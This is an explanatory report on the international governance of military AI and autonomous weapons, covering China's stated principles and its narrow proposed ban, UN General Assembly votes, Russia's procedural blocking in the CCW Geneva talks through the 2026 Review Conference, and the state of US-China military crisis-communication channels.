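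In October 2023 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a broader plan, the *Global AI Governance Initiative*. It is mainly about civilian AI, and its only specific request on military AI is that all countries, "especially major countries", should be prudent and responsible. In the plan, China also wants AI rules to be decided by consensus, opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development of AI, and supports UN discussions on creating an international institution to govern AI.

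The "human-centered" concept that Li presented in A Coruña has five principles: prudence and responsibility, putting people first, AI for good, "agile governance" and multilateralism. China uses "agile governance" to mean assessing risks early and regulating systems by category while leaving room for innovation. Mao had listed the same five principles after the Seoul summit, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs repeated them to the UN in *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025).

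China's language has changed little since A Coruña. In March 2026 a journalist asked a Chinese defence ministry spokesman about reports that the Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of American companies' AI models. The spokesman called for "human primacy" in military AI, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). In June China's disarmament ambassador told a UN meeting that all relevant weapons should remain under human control at all times, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026).

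China's declared principles therefore changed little between the summit it endorsed and the two it did not, while the summit texts changed much more. On paper, China's principles on human control are stricter than the A Coruña declaration, which calls only for an "appropriate" degree of human involvement. How strict they are in practice depends on what China counts as human control.

### The autonomous weapons China would ban

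China sets out its position most fully in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which it submitted to the CCW experts in Geneva. China divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. It proposes that states prohibit the unacceptable kind through a legal instrument, with the CCW ban on blinding lasers as a model, and that each country decide for itself how to regulate the acceptable kind.

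China defines an unacceptable autonomous weapon by five features. In 2018 it used the same five to define autonomous weapons in general, a definition that the forum post *China's position on autonomous weapons* calls "somewhat narrow". The table applies these features to the Harpy, an anti-radar drone that China bought from Israel.

| Feature | What China means by it | Does the Harpy have it? |
|---|---|---|
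| Lethality | The weapon carries a sufficient lethal payload. | Yes. It carries an explosive warhead. |
| Autonomy | No human intervenes or has control during the entire task. | Probably. It finds and attacks a radar by itself after launch. |
| No possibility of termination | Nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. | Only if its operators cannot call it back. |
| Indiscriminate killing | It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets. | No. It looks for radar signals. |
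| Evolution | It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond human expectations. | No. It follows fixed instructions. |

The Harpy would remain legal because China would ban only weapons with all five features. *Potential convergence confronts persistent obstinance at the GGE on autonomous weapons* (Acheson, 2022) describes how China defended this rule in Geneva. Canada worried that the emphasis on lethality could leave room for non-lethal weapons. China answered that states must consider the five features together and cannot single one out.

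A manufacturer could avoid the ban by removing any one feature. For example, the ban would not cover a drone that attacked everyone it found and that nobody could recall, if its software could not learn. Nor would it cover a drone that could learn but had a working off switch. A weapon with all five features would be nearly useless to an army, because its commander could not aim it, stop it or predict what it would do. The law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks, so the ban would add little to it.

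China also writes that the features of unacceptable weapons are "not limited to" these five. If a weapon must have every feature on the list to be banned, each addition narrows the ban rather than widening it.

China defends this narrow ban by arguing that autonomy in one part of an operation, such as finding a target, does not necessarily make a weapon indiscriminate, and that general prohibitions could weaken a country's legitimate defence. In 2022 seven European states, including France and Germany, also proposed a narrow ban, on lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. That ban would probably also allow a Harpy whose commander chose where and when to launch it. But the Europeans wanted states to keep appropriate human control over all other autonomous weapons, whereas China left the specific measures to each country.

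China's two categories, acceptable and unacceptable weapons, also leave a gap between them. Acceptable weapons must always be under human control, and people must be able to suspend them at any time. A Harpy that its operators could not recall would fail this test, but China's proposed ban would not cover it. China does not explain what states should do about weapons in neither category. Its general statements about human control, taken literally, would rule out many more weapons than the ban would.

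### Why China stopped endorsing the summit texts

China endorsed one summit document and refused to endorse two others. The Chinese government has not given an official reason for either refusal. The table compares four possible explanations with each of the three decisions.

| Explanation | Endorsed in The Hague | Declined in Seoul | Declined in A Coruña |
|---|---|---|---|
| China prefers the UN | Does not fit | Fits | Fits |
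| China rejects rules written by Washington and its allies | Fits poorly | Fits | Fits the allies, but not Washington |
| China objects to the nuclear clause | Fits | Fits | Fits poorly |
| China wants military freedom of action | Fits | Fits | Fits |

China does prefer the UN. It recommended the UN in The Hague, and China's *Working paper* (2025) calls the CCW the "most appropriate forum" for discussing autonomous weapons. The CCW's consensus rule also allows China to block a text it dislikes, while at a summit it can only decline to endorse one. But China joined the call to action in The Hague even though that summit was also outside the UN, and its 2025 submission to the UN welcomed "inclusive platforms" for discussion. The organisers in Seoul and A Coruña presented their work as a complement to the UN's, so states did not have to choose between them. The forum might matter more when a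 text contains real commitments, but then the commitments explain the refusal better than the forum does.

Chinese writers offer more support for the explanation that China is suspicious of Western rules. According to Geopolitechs, Jin Liang, a reporter for the Communist Party newspaper Beijing Daily, argues that the A Coruña declaration could entrench "Western-dominated technological hegemony" and that some provisions may contain ideological bias. The Seoul summit fits this explanation well because its blueprint mentions the American declaration and three of its five co-hosts were US allies. The blueprint's nuclear clause also repeats, almost word for word, a clause from the first version of the American declaration.

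But the Netherlands and South Korea also ran the summit in The Hague, and China supported the text from that summit a month before Zhu and Su complained about "small circles". The United States also declined at A Coruña, which makes China's refusal there hard to explain as a response to Washington. China may still have objected to Western rules in general, since at least 28 of the 45 states on Spain's list are European, though Pakistan, a close partner of China, evidently did not share that objection.

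The nuclear clause could explain China's first two decisions, since China endorsed the Hague text, which lacked the clause, and declined the Seoul text, which included it. GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* (2024) adds that the White House had previously disclosed China's refusal to make such a commitment. Two later events weaken this explanation. In November 2024, two months after Seoul, Xi affirmed with Biden in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2026, China declined a text that had no nuclear clause.

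The wording may explain part of this. The Seoul clause covers all actions critical to "informing" a nuclear decision, which could include software that analyses satellite images or warns of an attack. The Lima statement covers only the decision itself, so China could accept it and still reject the Seoul clause. China could also dislike the A Coruña text because it endorses the Seoul principles, but that reference is indirect, and no official or Chinese writer cited here complains about it.

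The passage on "irresponsible actors" may also have kept China from endorsing the Seoul text. China opposes technological barriers and might have expected the United States to use such wording to justify export controls. However, China's own 2021 paper also calls for measures against the proliferation of military AI, and China did not endorse the A Coruña text either, although it lacks the passage.

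A wish to keep its military freedom of action is the only explanation that fits all three of China's decisions. The texts became more specific from one summit to the next, and China endorsed only the vaguest. Jin writes that China is catching up in military AI and needs "strategic space" to develop and deploy it independently. China's narrow ban on autonomous weapons is consistent with the same wish. Yasmin Afina's remark that some governments were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies suggests that China was not alone in this concern.

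None of the texts, however, would have restricted China much. They create no legal duty, and the states that endorsed the Seoul text agreed that their efforts should not hamper research and development. Jin criticizes the A Coruña declaration as vague and non-binding, which is hard to reconcile with his fear that it will constrain China.

A specific text can still cause political problems for a state that endorses it. After Seoul, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, wrote that principles and agreements were necessary "to confront countries that break rules", DW reports. A state that had endorsed audit trails and legal reviews could expect questions about them, perhaps from governments it regards as hostile. It would then have to reveal more about its armed forces or appear to have broken its word. Such questions would be unlikely with a text as vague as the one in The Hague.

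China probably refused both because it wants military freedom and because it distrusts the governments that drafted the texts. It seems willing to endorse general principles from almost anyone but does not want Western governments to judge its armed forces by detailed standards that they wrote. The nuclear clause may have been an additional reason in Seoul. If China endorsed similar procedures in a UN document that it had helped to negotiate, its main objection would be to who drafted the earlier texts. If it refused again, military freedom would be the better explanation.

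### The American refusal in 2026

Describing the summits as a US-backed effort that China declined to join was reasonable in 2024 but no longer accurate by February 2026. In 2024 the United States had endorsed both summit texts and had its own declaration with dozens of supporters.

The American position had begun to change before A Coruña. In October 2025 the United States voted against a UN resolution on responsible military AI, although it had supported an earlier one, according to Just Security. The Trump administration said the resolution could lead to a "global governance regime" with central control over AI and American forces, and that making such decisions at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. The A Coruña declaration takes note of UN resolutions on this subject, so the administration would have had trouble reconciling an endorsement with its vote.

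Jin gives another explanation for the American refusal, arguing that Washington wants to keep its technological lead and prefers rules made in "small-circle" groups of allies to rules it must negotiate with China. The first motive is plausible and resembles his account of China's own motives. The second doesn't fit A Coruña well, because Spain, the Netherlands and South Korea, all US allies, ran that summit, and Britain, Japan, Australia and Canada endorsed the result. If Washington simply preferred rules made by its allies, it had little reason to refuse these.

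The United States and China were both among the 50 of 85 attending countries that did not endorse the A Coruña text at the summit. The endorsers were therefore not following the United States, and the states that declined were not a Chinese camp. Some endorsers, such as Norway and the Philippines, had also been missing from the US-led Political Declaration in early 2024.

China's refusal in Seoul separated it from the United States and most US allies, so hostility to American leadership was an obvious explanation. Hostility alone cannot explain China's refusal in A Coruña, where the United States also refused. The shared refusal does not show that the two governments agree about military AI. The Trump administration objects to global governance of AI through the UN, while China says it wants the UN to have a larger role.

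## Russia in the UN votes and the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Russia's absence from the summit texts is weaker evidence of its policy than China's is, because the organisers in The Hague and Seoul did not invite Russia. It is unclear whether Spain invited Russia to A Coruña. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, an article from a Canadian think tank, lists Russia among the states that "refused to sign" the declaration there, but that does not show that Russia attended.

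The exclusion caused some resentment at the UN. When the General Assembly's First Committee debated a draft resolution on autonomous weapons on 1 November 2023, Iran's representative objected to a paragraph that referred to "an event that intentionally excludes certain Member States", according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. He did not name the event, but the description fits the summit in The Hague. The UN's verbatim record shows that Russia's delegate announced a vote against the same paragraph.

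Russia has a seat in the General Assembly and in the CCW, and it has opposed new texts on military AI in both. Its conduct there is much better evidence of what it wants than its absence from the US-led declarations.

### Votes in the General Assembly

States vote on UN disarmament resolutions twice, in the General Assembly's First Committee in October or November and then in the full Assembly, usually in December. The Assembly can use these resolutions to request reports or start talks. Since 2023, states have voted on resolutions on three subjects related to military AI.

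| Vote | Subject | For–against–abstaining | Russia | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 (committee) | Autonomous weapons | 164–5–8 | Against | Abstained | For |
| 2 December 2024 | Autonomous weapons | 166–3–15 | Against (in committee) | – | – |
| Autumn 2024 | AI in the military domain | – | – | – | For |
| 1 December 2025 | Autonomous weapons | 164–6–7 | Against | Abstained | Against |
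| 1 December 2025 | AI in the military domain | 167–5–5 | Against | For | Against |
| 1 December 2025 | AI in nuclear command and control | 118–9–44 | Against | Not against | Against |
| October 2026 (committee) | Autonomous weapons | 163–5–9 | Against | Abstained | Against |

Dashes mark unconfirmed totals and votes. Any votes on the other two subjects in autumn 2026 are also unconfirmed. The 2024 total comes from Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024), and Russia confirmed its 2024 vote in the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024). The 2025 figures come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, and the October 2026 figures come from The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*.

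China's two entries without an abstention are inferred from the UN's lists of how states voted. On AI in the military domain, the UN names every state that opposed the text or abstained. China is on neither list and took part in another vote at the same meeting, so it almost certainly voted in favour. On nuclear command and control, the UN names only the nine opponents. China is not among them, so it may have abstained or voted in favour.

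Russia has not changed sides. It was among the opponents in every vote for which its position is known.

The United States did change its position between 2023 and 2025. In 2023 its representative supported the resolution on autonomous weapons, in which the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and write a report, but she said the United States would not support a parallel process that undermined the CCW's expert group. Human Rights Watch reports that a year later the United States was the most prominent of the few states that opposed a mandate for treaty negotiations, and the Assembly settled for informal consultations in New York. In December 2025 the United States voted against all three texts.

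Part of the reason may be that the resolutions on autonomous weapons had become more ambitious. In 2025 the UN General Assembly, in *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, asked the CCW's member states to finish their work on the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". But the Assembly was sending the matter to the CCW, the forum Washington had defended in 2023.

The wording explains even less about the American vote on AI in the military domain, because that resolution only arranged informal exchanges in Geneva. The Trump administration's general opposition to governing AI through the UN explains the vote better, so the change of government seems to have mattered more than any change in the texts. States held the exchanges in 2026, and the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* reports that many participants worried that faster decisions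 would leave commanders less time for judgment.

The Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons until states abolish the weapons. Russia, the United States, Britain and France voted against. But the United States, Britain and France had already promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. They may have disliked a demand that covered whole networks of sensors and communications, or one that came mainly from states without nuclear weapons. So a vote against this text, including Russia's, does not show that a government wants machines to launch missiles.

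China abstained in UN votes on autonomous weapons in 2023, 2025 and 2026. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told AFP that China has maintained a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". Abstaining fits with China's own proposal for a very narrow ban.

### Russia's use of procedure in Geneva

The CCW's consensus rule lets Russia block a decision alone in Geneva, whereas more than 160 states can outvote it in New York. Russia was blocking decisions in Geneva long before 2026. In November 2018, member states failed to move the talks on autonomous weapons to a higher level, mainly because Russia and a few others objected, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Blocks Move on Killer Robots Ban*. The Review Conference of December 2021 also ended without a conclusive agreement.

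Many of Russia's objections have been about procedure. Stop Killer Robots describes a 2022 expert meeting at which Russia complained of discriminatory barriers to its participation and blocked basic decisions for two days. The Brazilian chair then made the meeting informal so that delegates could still talk. Live streaming stopped. Campaigners asked the chair to continue it, and he agreed, but Russia refused.

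Similarly, at the annual meeting in November 2024, Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if the other states restricted the role of observers, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting made informal due to Russia’s objections to civil society* (2024). The 2025 meeting lasted 31 minutes. Delegates skipped the general debate and went straight to their report, Reaching Critical Will notes.

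The expert group still made progress, working from a "rolling text" that its chair revised between sessions. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of this text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). Stop Killer Robots (2026) reported that the number had passed 70 by August 2026, including 66 CCW members.

On 4 September 2026 the group adopted its final report by consensus. The report set out elements for an instrument but left open whether the instrument would be binding. Russia and the United States had weakened the draft before it was adopted. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* (2026) reports that their delegations spent about 15 hours amending it and removed a requirement for a person to check targets identified by AI before a strike. That requirement was relevant to decision-support systems as well as autonomous weapons.

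### The Review Conference of November 2026

CCW states hold a Review Conference every five years. Before the seventh one opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a new protocol, a binding agreement attached to the convention. They wanted to finish within a year. Early in the week, a clear majority supported a separate proposal with a deadline of 2028, Løvold reports.

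In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaigning organisations argued that the preparatory work for a treaty was complete, because states had identified its elements in more than a decade of talks. They wanted a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

On the first morning, Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, take part in the debate. It accused the EU of politicising the talks, according to the Russian-language outlet The Insider (2026). The conference could not adopt an agenda without consensus on the observers, and the formal session stopped before noon. Six hours later, the Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, was still trying to resolve what he called a "procedural impasse". Russia's representative promised "full, positive and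 constructive support".

States spent much of the week in informal, closed-door talks. The United States proposed spending five years discussing optional guidelines, according to KIOS's *Killer robots* (2026), a public radio report. HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* reports that on Thursday the Russian delegation repeatedly asked for changes to the draft report, some to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons. France tried to gather support for a mix of binding and non-binding provisions.

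The conference was due to end on Friday. That evening the delegates had to continue in a smaller room upstairs because technicians were preparing the main hall for the opening ceremony of the world chess championship. Shortly before midnight, a crowd of delegates gathered around Russia's representative. Løvold's account shows how the central sentence changed over the week.

| Time | What the draft asked states to do |
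|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate", with "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Work on an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
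| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The majority had given up its demand for a treaty by 2:00 on Saturday, since the draft no longer specified whether the instrument would be binding. Russia still objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed. Delegates announced the compromise at about 4:30. They have until 2028 to produce the instrument.

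The loss of "prohibitions and restrictions" may matter more than the change of verb, which has received the most attention. Diplomats have also used "elaborate" for work that ended in a treaty. But without "prohibitions and restrictions", states have not even agreed that the instrument should limit any weapon. A state that wants only a summary of existing law can say that this would fulfil the mandate.

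The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Thöni called the result "concrete" and expected it to help states decide which weapons to ban and which to regulate. It may, but each decision along the way will again need consensus.

### What the three powers wanted

Konstantin Vorontsov, a deputy director in the Russian foreign ministry's arms-control department, told the conference that Russia wanted further work on terminology, how existing law applies and ways to ensure human control, according to *Машинальный ответ* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Russia could accept discussion of all these subjects, but the head of its delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind.

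Some delegates suspected this was a tactic. A negotiator who says his capital won't let him compromise can wait for others to concede, as the other delegations repeatedly did that night. Russia got nearly everything it wanted, whether or not the instructions were real.

The United States wanted guidelines without legal force and did not support a binding treaty, though its delegates mentioned that Trump and Xi had discussed human control over autonomous weapons that same week. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”* (2026) reports that diplomats told The Guardian the Russians deliberately obstructed the talks while the Americans looked for a way to reach consensus. But Løvold, a campaigner for a treaty, blames both governments for weakening the text.

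On the last night of the talks, a diplomat told AFP that only one delegation was "actively opposing" a process focused on negotiations, according to HeadTopics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, replied that "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries were behind Russia. Both accounts can be true, since the United States opposed a binding result and Russia opposed even the word "negotiate". Because Russia held out to the end, Washington never had to say publicly whether it would have accepted Saturday's 2:00 draft.

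Several other countries, like Russia and the United States, did not want new law on autonomous weapons. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred an agreement without legal force, and Israel opposed binding rules. The more than 100 states that wanted new law did not include several of the countries most able to build these weapons.

China's position is the least clear. RBC-Ukraine and Antena 3 relay The Guardian's report that China was among the states that supported a new protocol or were ready to support one. Either position would go further than China's abstention in New York a month earlier. But The Guardian does not separate the states that supported a protocol from those that were only ready to, and it counts European and NATO states in the same group even though it reports that Britain, France and Germany opposed new binding law. The report is therefore weak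 evidence that China pressed for a treaty.

China's readiness would be consistent with its proposal for a narrow ban, since it could welcome a protocol and still oppose most of what the seven sponsors wanted in it. The final decision does not establish whether China was ready, because every state present had to accept the text, and China's consent shows only that it found the word "elaborate" acceptable.

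### Russia's arguments and the replies

Russia's main argument is that existing law is enough. Vorontsov said that international law fully applies to autonomous weapons and needs no modernisation. Russia had said the same in 2023, when it also rejected any binding instrument or moratorium. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's diplomatic academy, explained the reasoning to Kommersant, saying that armed forces must distinguish soldiers from civilians, keep harm to civilians proportionate and take precautions, however automated their weapons are.

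Supporters of a treaty can accept all of this and still want new rules. A commander has to judge whether an attack is lawful, but someone who launches an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit or when. The International Committee of the Red Cross contrasts this with a bullet, which flies along a predictable path. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds told KIOS that the commander remains accountable, because "you cannot hold a machine accountable for a violation of the law". The general rules set no standard for how predictable a weapon must be before a commander may use it, but a protocol could set one.

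The CCW is evidence against the claim that general law makes specific rules unnecessary. It has five protocols on particular kinds of weapons, including blinding lasers, although the general law of war already applied to those weapons.

Russia does not apply its argument everywhere, and evidently sees a use for specific new treaties when it wants the limits they contain. In 2008 it joined China in proposing a treaty against placing weapons in outer space, even though the Outer Space Treaty already prohibited nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit. In December 2025, 123 states voted to urge early work based on an updated version of that draft.

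Russia also argues that states must agree on a definition of autonomous weapons before regulating them. Kozyulin said Moscow fears that a ban on "killer robots" could cover highly automated systems that armed forces already use. This concern is reasonable, because a defence against incoming missiles may have to fire faster than a person can react, and a badly written definition could include such a system.

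The argument weakened in September 2026, when 128 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Since the expert group works by consensus, Russia must have accepted the text, yet Vorontsov was still asking for work on terminology ten weeks later. The text may be too loose for a treaty, but negotiators could tighten it and write exceptions for defensive systems. Countries usually settle such boundaries by negotiating, so an unfinished definition is a poor reason to refuse to start negotiations.

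Russia's argument about the forum is stronger. In 2023 it called the CCW's expert group the "sole ideal forum" because the group includes the states that lead the research and balances humanitarian concerns against legitimate defence. It argued that moving the subject elsewhere would fragment the discussion, and it pointed to the expert group again in a 2025 statement on military AI. The United States made much the same case in 2023. A treaty without the main military powers would leave most of the relevant weapons unregulated, and Kozyulin gives the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 as an example of a hurried agreement that changed little in practice.

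Human Rights Watch prefers the General Assembly because every UN member can take part and states can also discuss ethics, human rights and the spread of these weapons. Critics of the CCW add that it has adopted no new law on weapons for about 30 years. States that wanted to ban cluster munitions negotiated outside the CCW and concluded a treaty in 2008.

Russia's behaviour weakens its case for the CCW. In 2023 it told the First Committee that the expert group was operating successfully, a year after it had held up one of the group's meetings for two days. It has since forced two larger CCW meetings into informal sessions. This conduct makes more sense if Russia values the CCW mainly because it can veto decisions there than if it believes the CCW is the best place to deal with autonomous weapons.

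Russia also complains that the UN resolutions discuss only the dangers of autonomous weapons. It says that these weapons can help in defence and against terrorists, be more effective than a human operator and make errors less likely. The United States and Israel also say that new technology can make weapons more accurate. They may be right about some systems, but the protocol that campaigners proposed would regulate many autonomous weapons instead of banning them, so states could keep the accurate ones. Hinds, however, objects to leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm at all, and says better technology cannot fix that problem.

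### Russia's interest in the weapons

Russia has a military reason to avoid limits, because it is fighting a war in which drones play a large part. Stop Killer Robots says that armed forces have already tested or deployed autonomous weapons, including in Ukraine. Campaigners at the conference suggested that Russia wanted to keep observers out to avoid hearing criticism of its own use of such weapons.

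The evidence that Russia has used weapons that select and attack people on their own is weaker than the accusation. AFP reported such use as an allegation on 16 November 2026. Five days later, KIOS described the drones killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza as semi-autonomous, with humans still in control from a distance. Kommersant writes more loosely of weapons with "elements" of AI in Ukraine, Gaza and the conflict around Iran. A drone may use software to follow a target that a person has chosen, which is very different from choosing the target itself. These reports support the claim that Russia has an interest in more autonomy, but they do not establish that it has used fully autonomous weapons against people.

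Russia's policy also predates the full-scale war. Russia was exhibiting robotic weapons in 2017 and blocked a step forward in the CCW in 2018, more than three years before the invasion of February 2022. The war has probably given it a stronger reason to keep that policy.

Military need does not fully explain Russia's refusal either, because Ukraine has the same need but was among the states that supported a protocol or were ready to. RBC-Ukraine reports that Ukrainian operators increasingly assign a task to a group of drones instead of flying each one by hand, though manufacturers expect people to keep the decision to strike. But unlike Russia, Ukraine depends on European governments, several of which sponsored the proposal. It may also expect any treaty to take effect only after the war.

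## The US-China military channels cut in 2022 and restored from late 2023

US and Chinese warships and military aircraft regularly meet near China's coast, and a Chinese pilot died in one of these encounters in 2001. The two militaries have six channels for preventing accidents or dealing with them. Officers would probably turn to these channels first if a drone or another AI system caused a military incident, although the governments did not design any of them with AI in mind.

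### The six channels

The two defence ministers talk by telephone or video and sometimes meet, usually on the sidelines of a conference in Asia. They rarely deal with the details of an encounter at sea. Their contact matters because it shows lower-ranking officers on both sides that they may talk too.

Theater commanders control the US and Chinese forces that encounter each other. The US commander heads Indo-Pacific Command. China's Eastern Theater Command covers the Taiwan Strait and the East China Sea, and its Southern Theater Command covers the South China Sea. A call between theater commanders could be especially useful in a crisis because they can order a ship to back off.

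The Defense Policy Coordination Talks are a roughly annual meeting of defence officials. At the 19th round, in December 2025, a US deputy assistant secretary met a Chinese major general, according to the US Department of War's *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2025). (The Trump administration also calls the Pentagon the Department of War.)

Under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, officers review recent encounters between ships and aircraft and discuss how to make them safer. The two defence ministers signed it in January 1998, and it was the first confidence-building mechanism between the two armed forces, according to United Daily News' *與川習會同時 美中舉行海上軍事安全磋商* (2026). Generals or admirals lead an annual meeting, and working groups also hold sessions.

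A secure telephone link has connected the two defence ministries since 2008. Either side can request a call, but the other has to agree to take it.

The sixth channel is a working group on crisis communications. It was new when it met in October 2020, according to the South China Morning Post's *Days before American poll, China and US militaries talk crisis prevention*. Its members discuss how the two sides could reach each other quickly in a crisis and how to review it afterwards, but they do not manage crises themselves.

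Only the channels between ministers and between commanders, and the telephone link, could help during a crisis. The other three are meetings that officials arrange weeks or months ahead, so they mainly help prevent crises.

### What China cut in August 2022

Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, on 2 and 3 August 2022. On 5 August the Chinese foreign ministry announced eight measures in response. Three cancelled the theatre commanders' talks, the Defense Policy Coordination Talks and the maritime meetings. The other five suspended cooperation on civilian matters such as climate change and illegal drugs.

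The ministry's list did not mention the telephone link, the working group or contact between defence ministers. The two defence ministers, Lloyd Austin and Wei Fenghe, met in Cambodia that November, three months after Pelosi's visit. Later press accounts are often imprecise about what was suspended. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, for example, reports that Beijing suspended "the hotline".

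Contact between the ministers broke down in 2023 for other reasons. In February, China declined a call about a balloon. In June, it refused a meeting in Singapore between Austin and Wei's successor, Li Shangfu. Austin called the refusal unfortunate (Yamaguchi, 2023, *US defense secretary calls China's refusal to meet unfortunate*). The United States had sanctioned Li in 2018 over China's purchases of Russian weapons, and Beijing wanted the sanctions lifted first.

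Biden and Xi agreed to restore the channels at Woodside, near San Francisco, on 15 November 2023. According to both governments' readouts, they would resume high-level military communication, the policy talks and the maritime meetings, and theatre commanders would speak by telephone. In the Chinese readout, Beijing added that high-level contact would resume "on the basis of equality and respect". (The presidents also agreed to government talks on AI, which took place in Geneva in May 2024.)

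### What has resumed since Woodside

The table shows how things stood on 3 December 2026.

| Channel | Cancelled in August 2022? | First contact after Woodside | Later refusals and gaps | Latest reported contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence ministers | No | 16 April 2024, by video | China refused to meet in November 2024 | 31 October 2025, in Kuala Lumpur, then a call |
| Theatre commanders | Yes | September 2024, by video | Nearly two years without contact | Around the end of August 2026, in Victoria, Canada |
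| Defense Policy Coordination Talks | Yes | January 2024 | Fifteen months between September 2024 and December 2025 | 15–16 December 2025, in Washington |
| Maritime meetings | Yes | April 2024 | No refusal reported | 18–20 November 2026, in Shanghai |
| Defence telephone link | No | Not public | No refusal reported since February 2023 | Not public |
| Crisis-communications working group | No | Not public | No refusal reported | 2–3 November 2026, in Washington |

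Robertson (2024) reported in *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks* that Austin's video call with Dong Jun, who had replaced Li, was one of many conversations through which American officials were trying to improve relations. Seven months later, Dong refused to meet Austin at a conference in Laos, and Beijing blamed US arms sales to Taiwan. Robertson's *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (2024) described the refusal as the first breakdown in military talks in a year.

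The two countries' defence ministers did not speak again until September 2025, after Pete Hegseth had succeeded Austin. In that call Dong warned that any attempt to use Taiwan to contain China would fail, according to the Greek news site Reporter.gr. They met in Kuala Lumpur on 31 October, and Hegseth wrote the next day that they had agreed to "set up military-to-military channels", according to TRT World's *US, China agree to set up military-to-military channels to ease tensions*. Several channels were already working, so this can't have meant starting from nothing. The Pentagon had been asking for more talks between theatre commanders in particular, according to TRT World's *US vows to 'stoutly defend' interests as China signals readiness*.

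Contact between commanders developed slowly. Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of Indo-Pacific Command, spoke by video with General Wu Yanan of the Southern Theater Command in September 2024, according to International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Chief and US Pacific Command Head Reportedly Preparing for a Diplomatic* (2026). He did not meet Wu's counterpart in the Eastern Theater Command, General Yang Zhibin, until a conference in Canada in 2026. Press accounts differ on whether they met in August or September. Late August is more likely, because the Chinese defence ministry had announced Yang's trip by 4 September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

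The maritime meetings have been the most reliable channel. Officers met in Shanghai in April 2025, as a tariff war was beginning, and in Hawaii that November. They met again in Hawaii in May 2026 and in Shanghai that November. These meetings attract little attention and commit neither government to much, which may explain why they continued when relations were poor. The ministers' meetings are far more visible, so refusing one is an easy way for Beijing to show displeasure.

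### The memorandum that Beijing announced

Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September 2026. Both governments announced that they would speed up work on military crisis communications, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Only China mentioned a specific document. The two armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a short bulletin. (The channel for AI incidents agreed at the same summit is separate.)

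The White House left the memorandum out of its list of summit results, and neither the Pentagon nor Indo-Pacific Command had confirmed it by 27 September, according to World Journal's *美中兩軍擬簽危機溝通備忘錄* (2026), which relays reporting by the South China Morning Post. China did not explain whether the memorandum would create a new hotline, set procedures for the existing ones or define which events should lead to a call. World Journal's *北京稱中美將簽軍事備忘錄* (2026) cites unnamed sources who described a plan for crisis contacts at three levels: presidents, ministers and front-line commanders. The most important part would be a direct line between Indo-Pacific Command and the Eastern Theater Command.

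The crisis-communications working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The two delegations agreed on the importance of "practical" communication measures and discussed additional channels, according to the Pentagon statement in Diário de Notícias' *China e EUA acordam reforçar comunicação militar para reduzir riscos de conflito*. That newspaper and UA.News call this the group's first meeting, but China's defence ministry counts it as the fourth. The group existed before the September summit, though the summit may have given it more to do.

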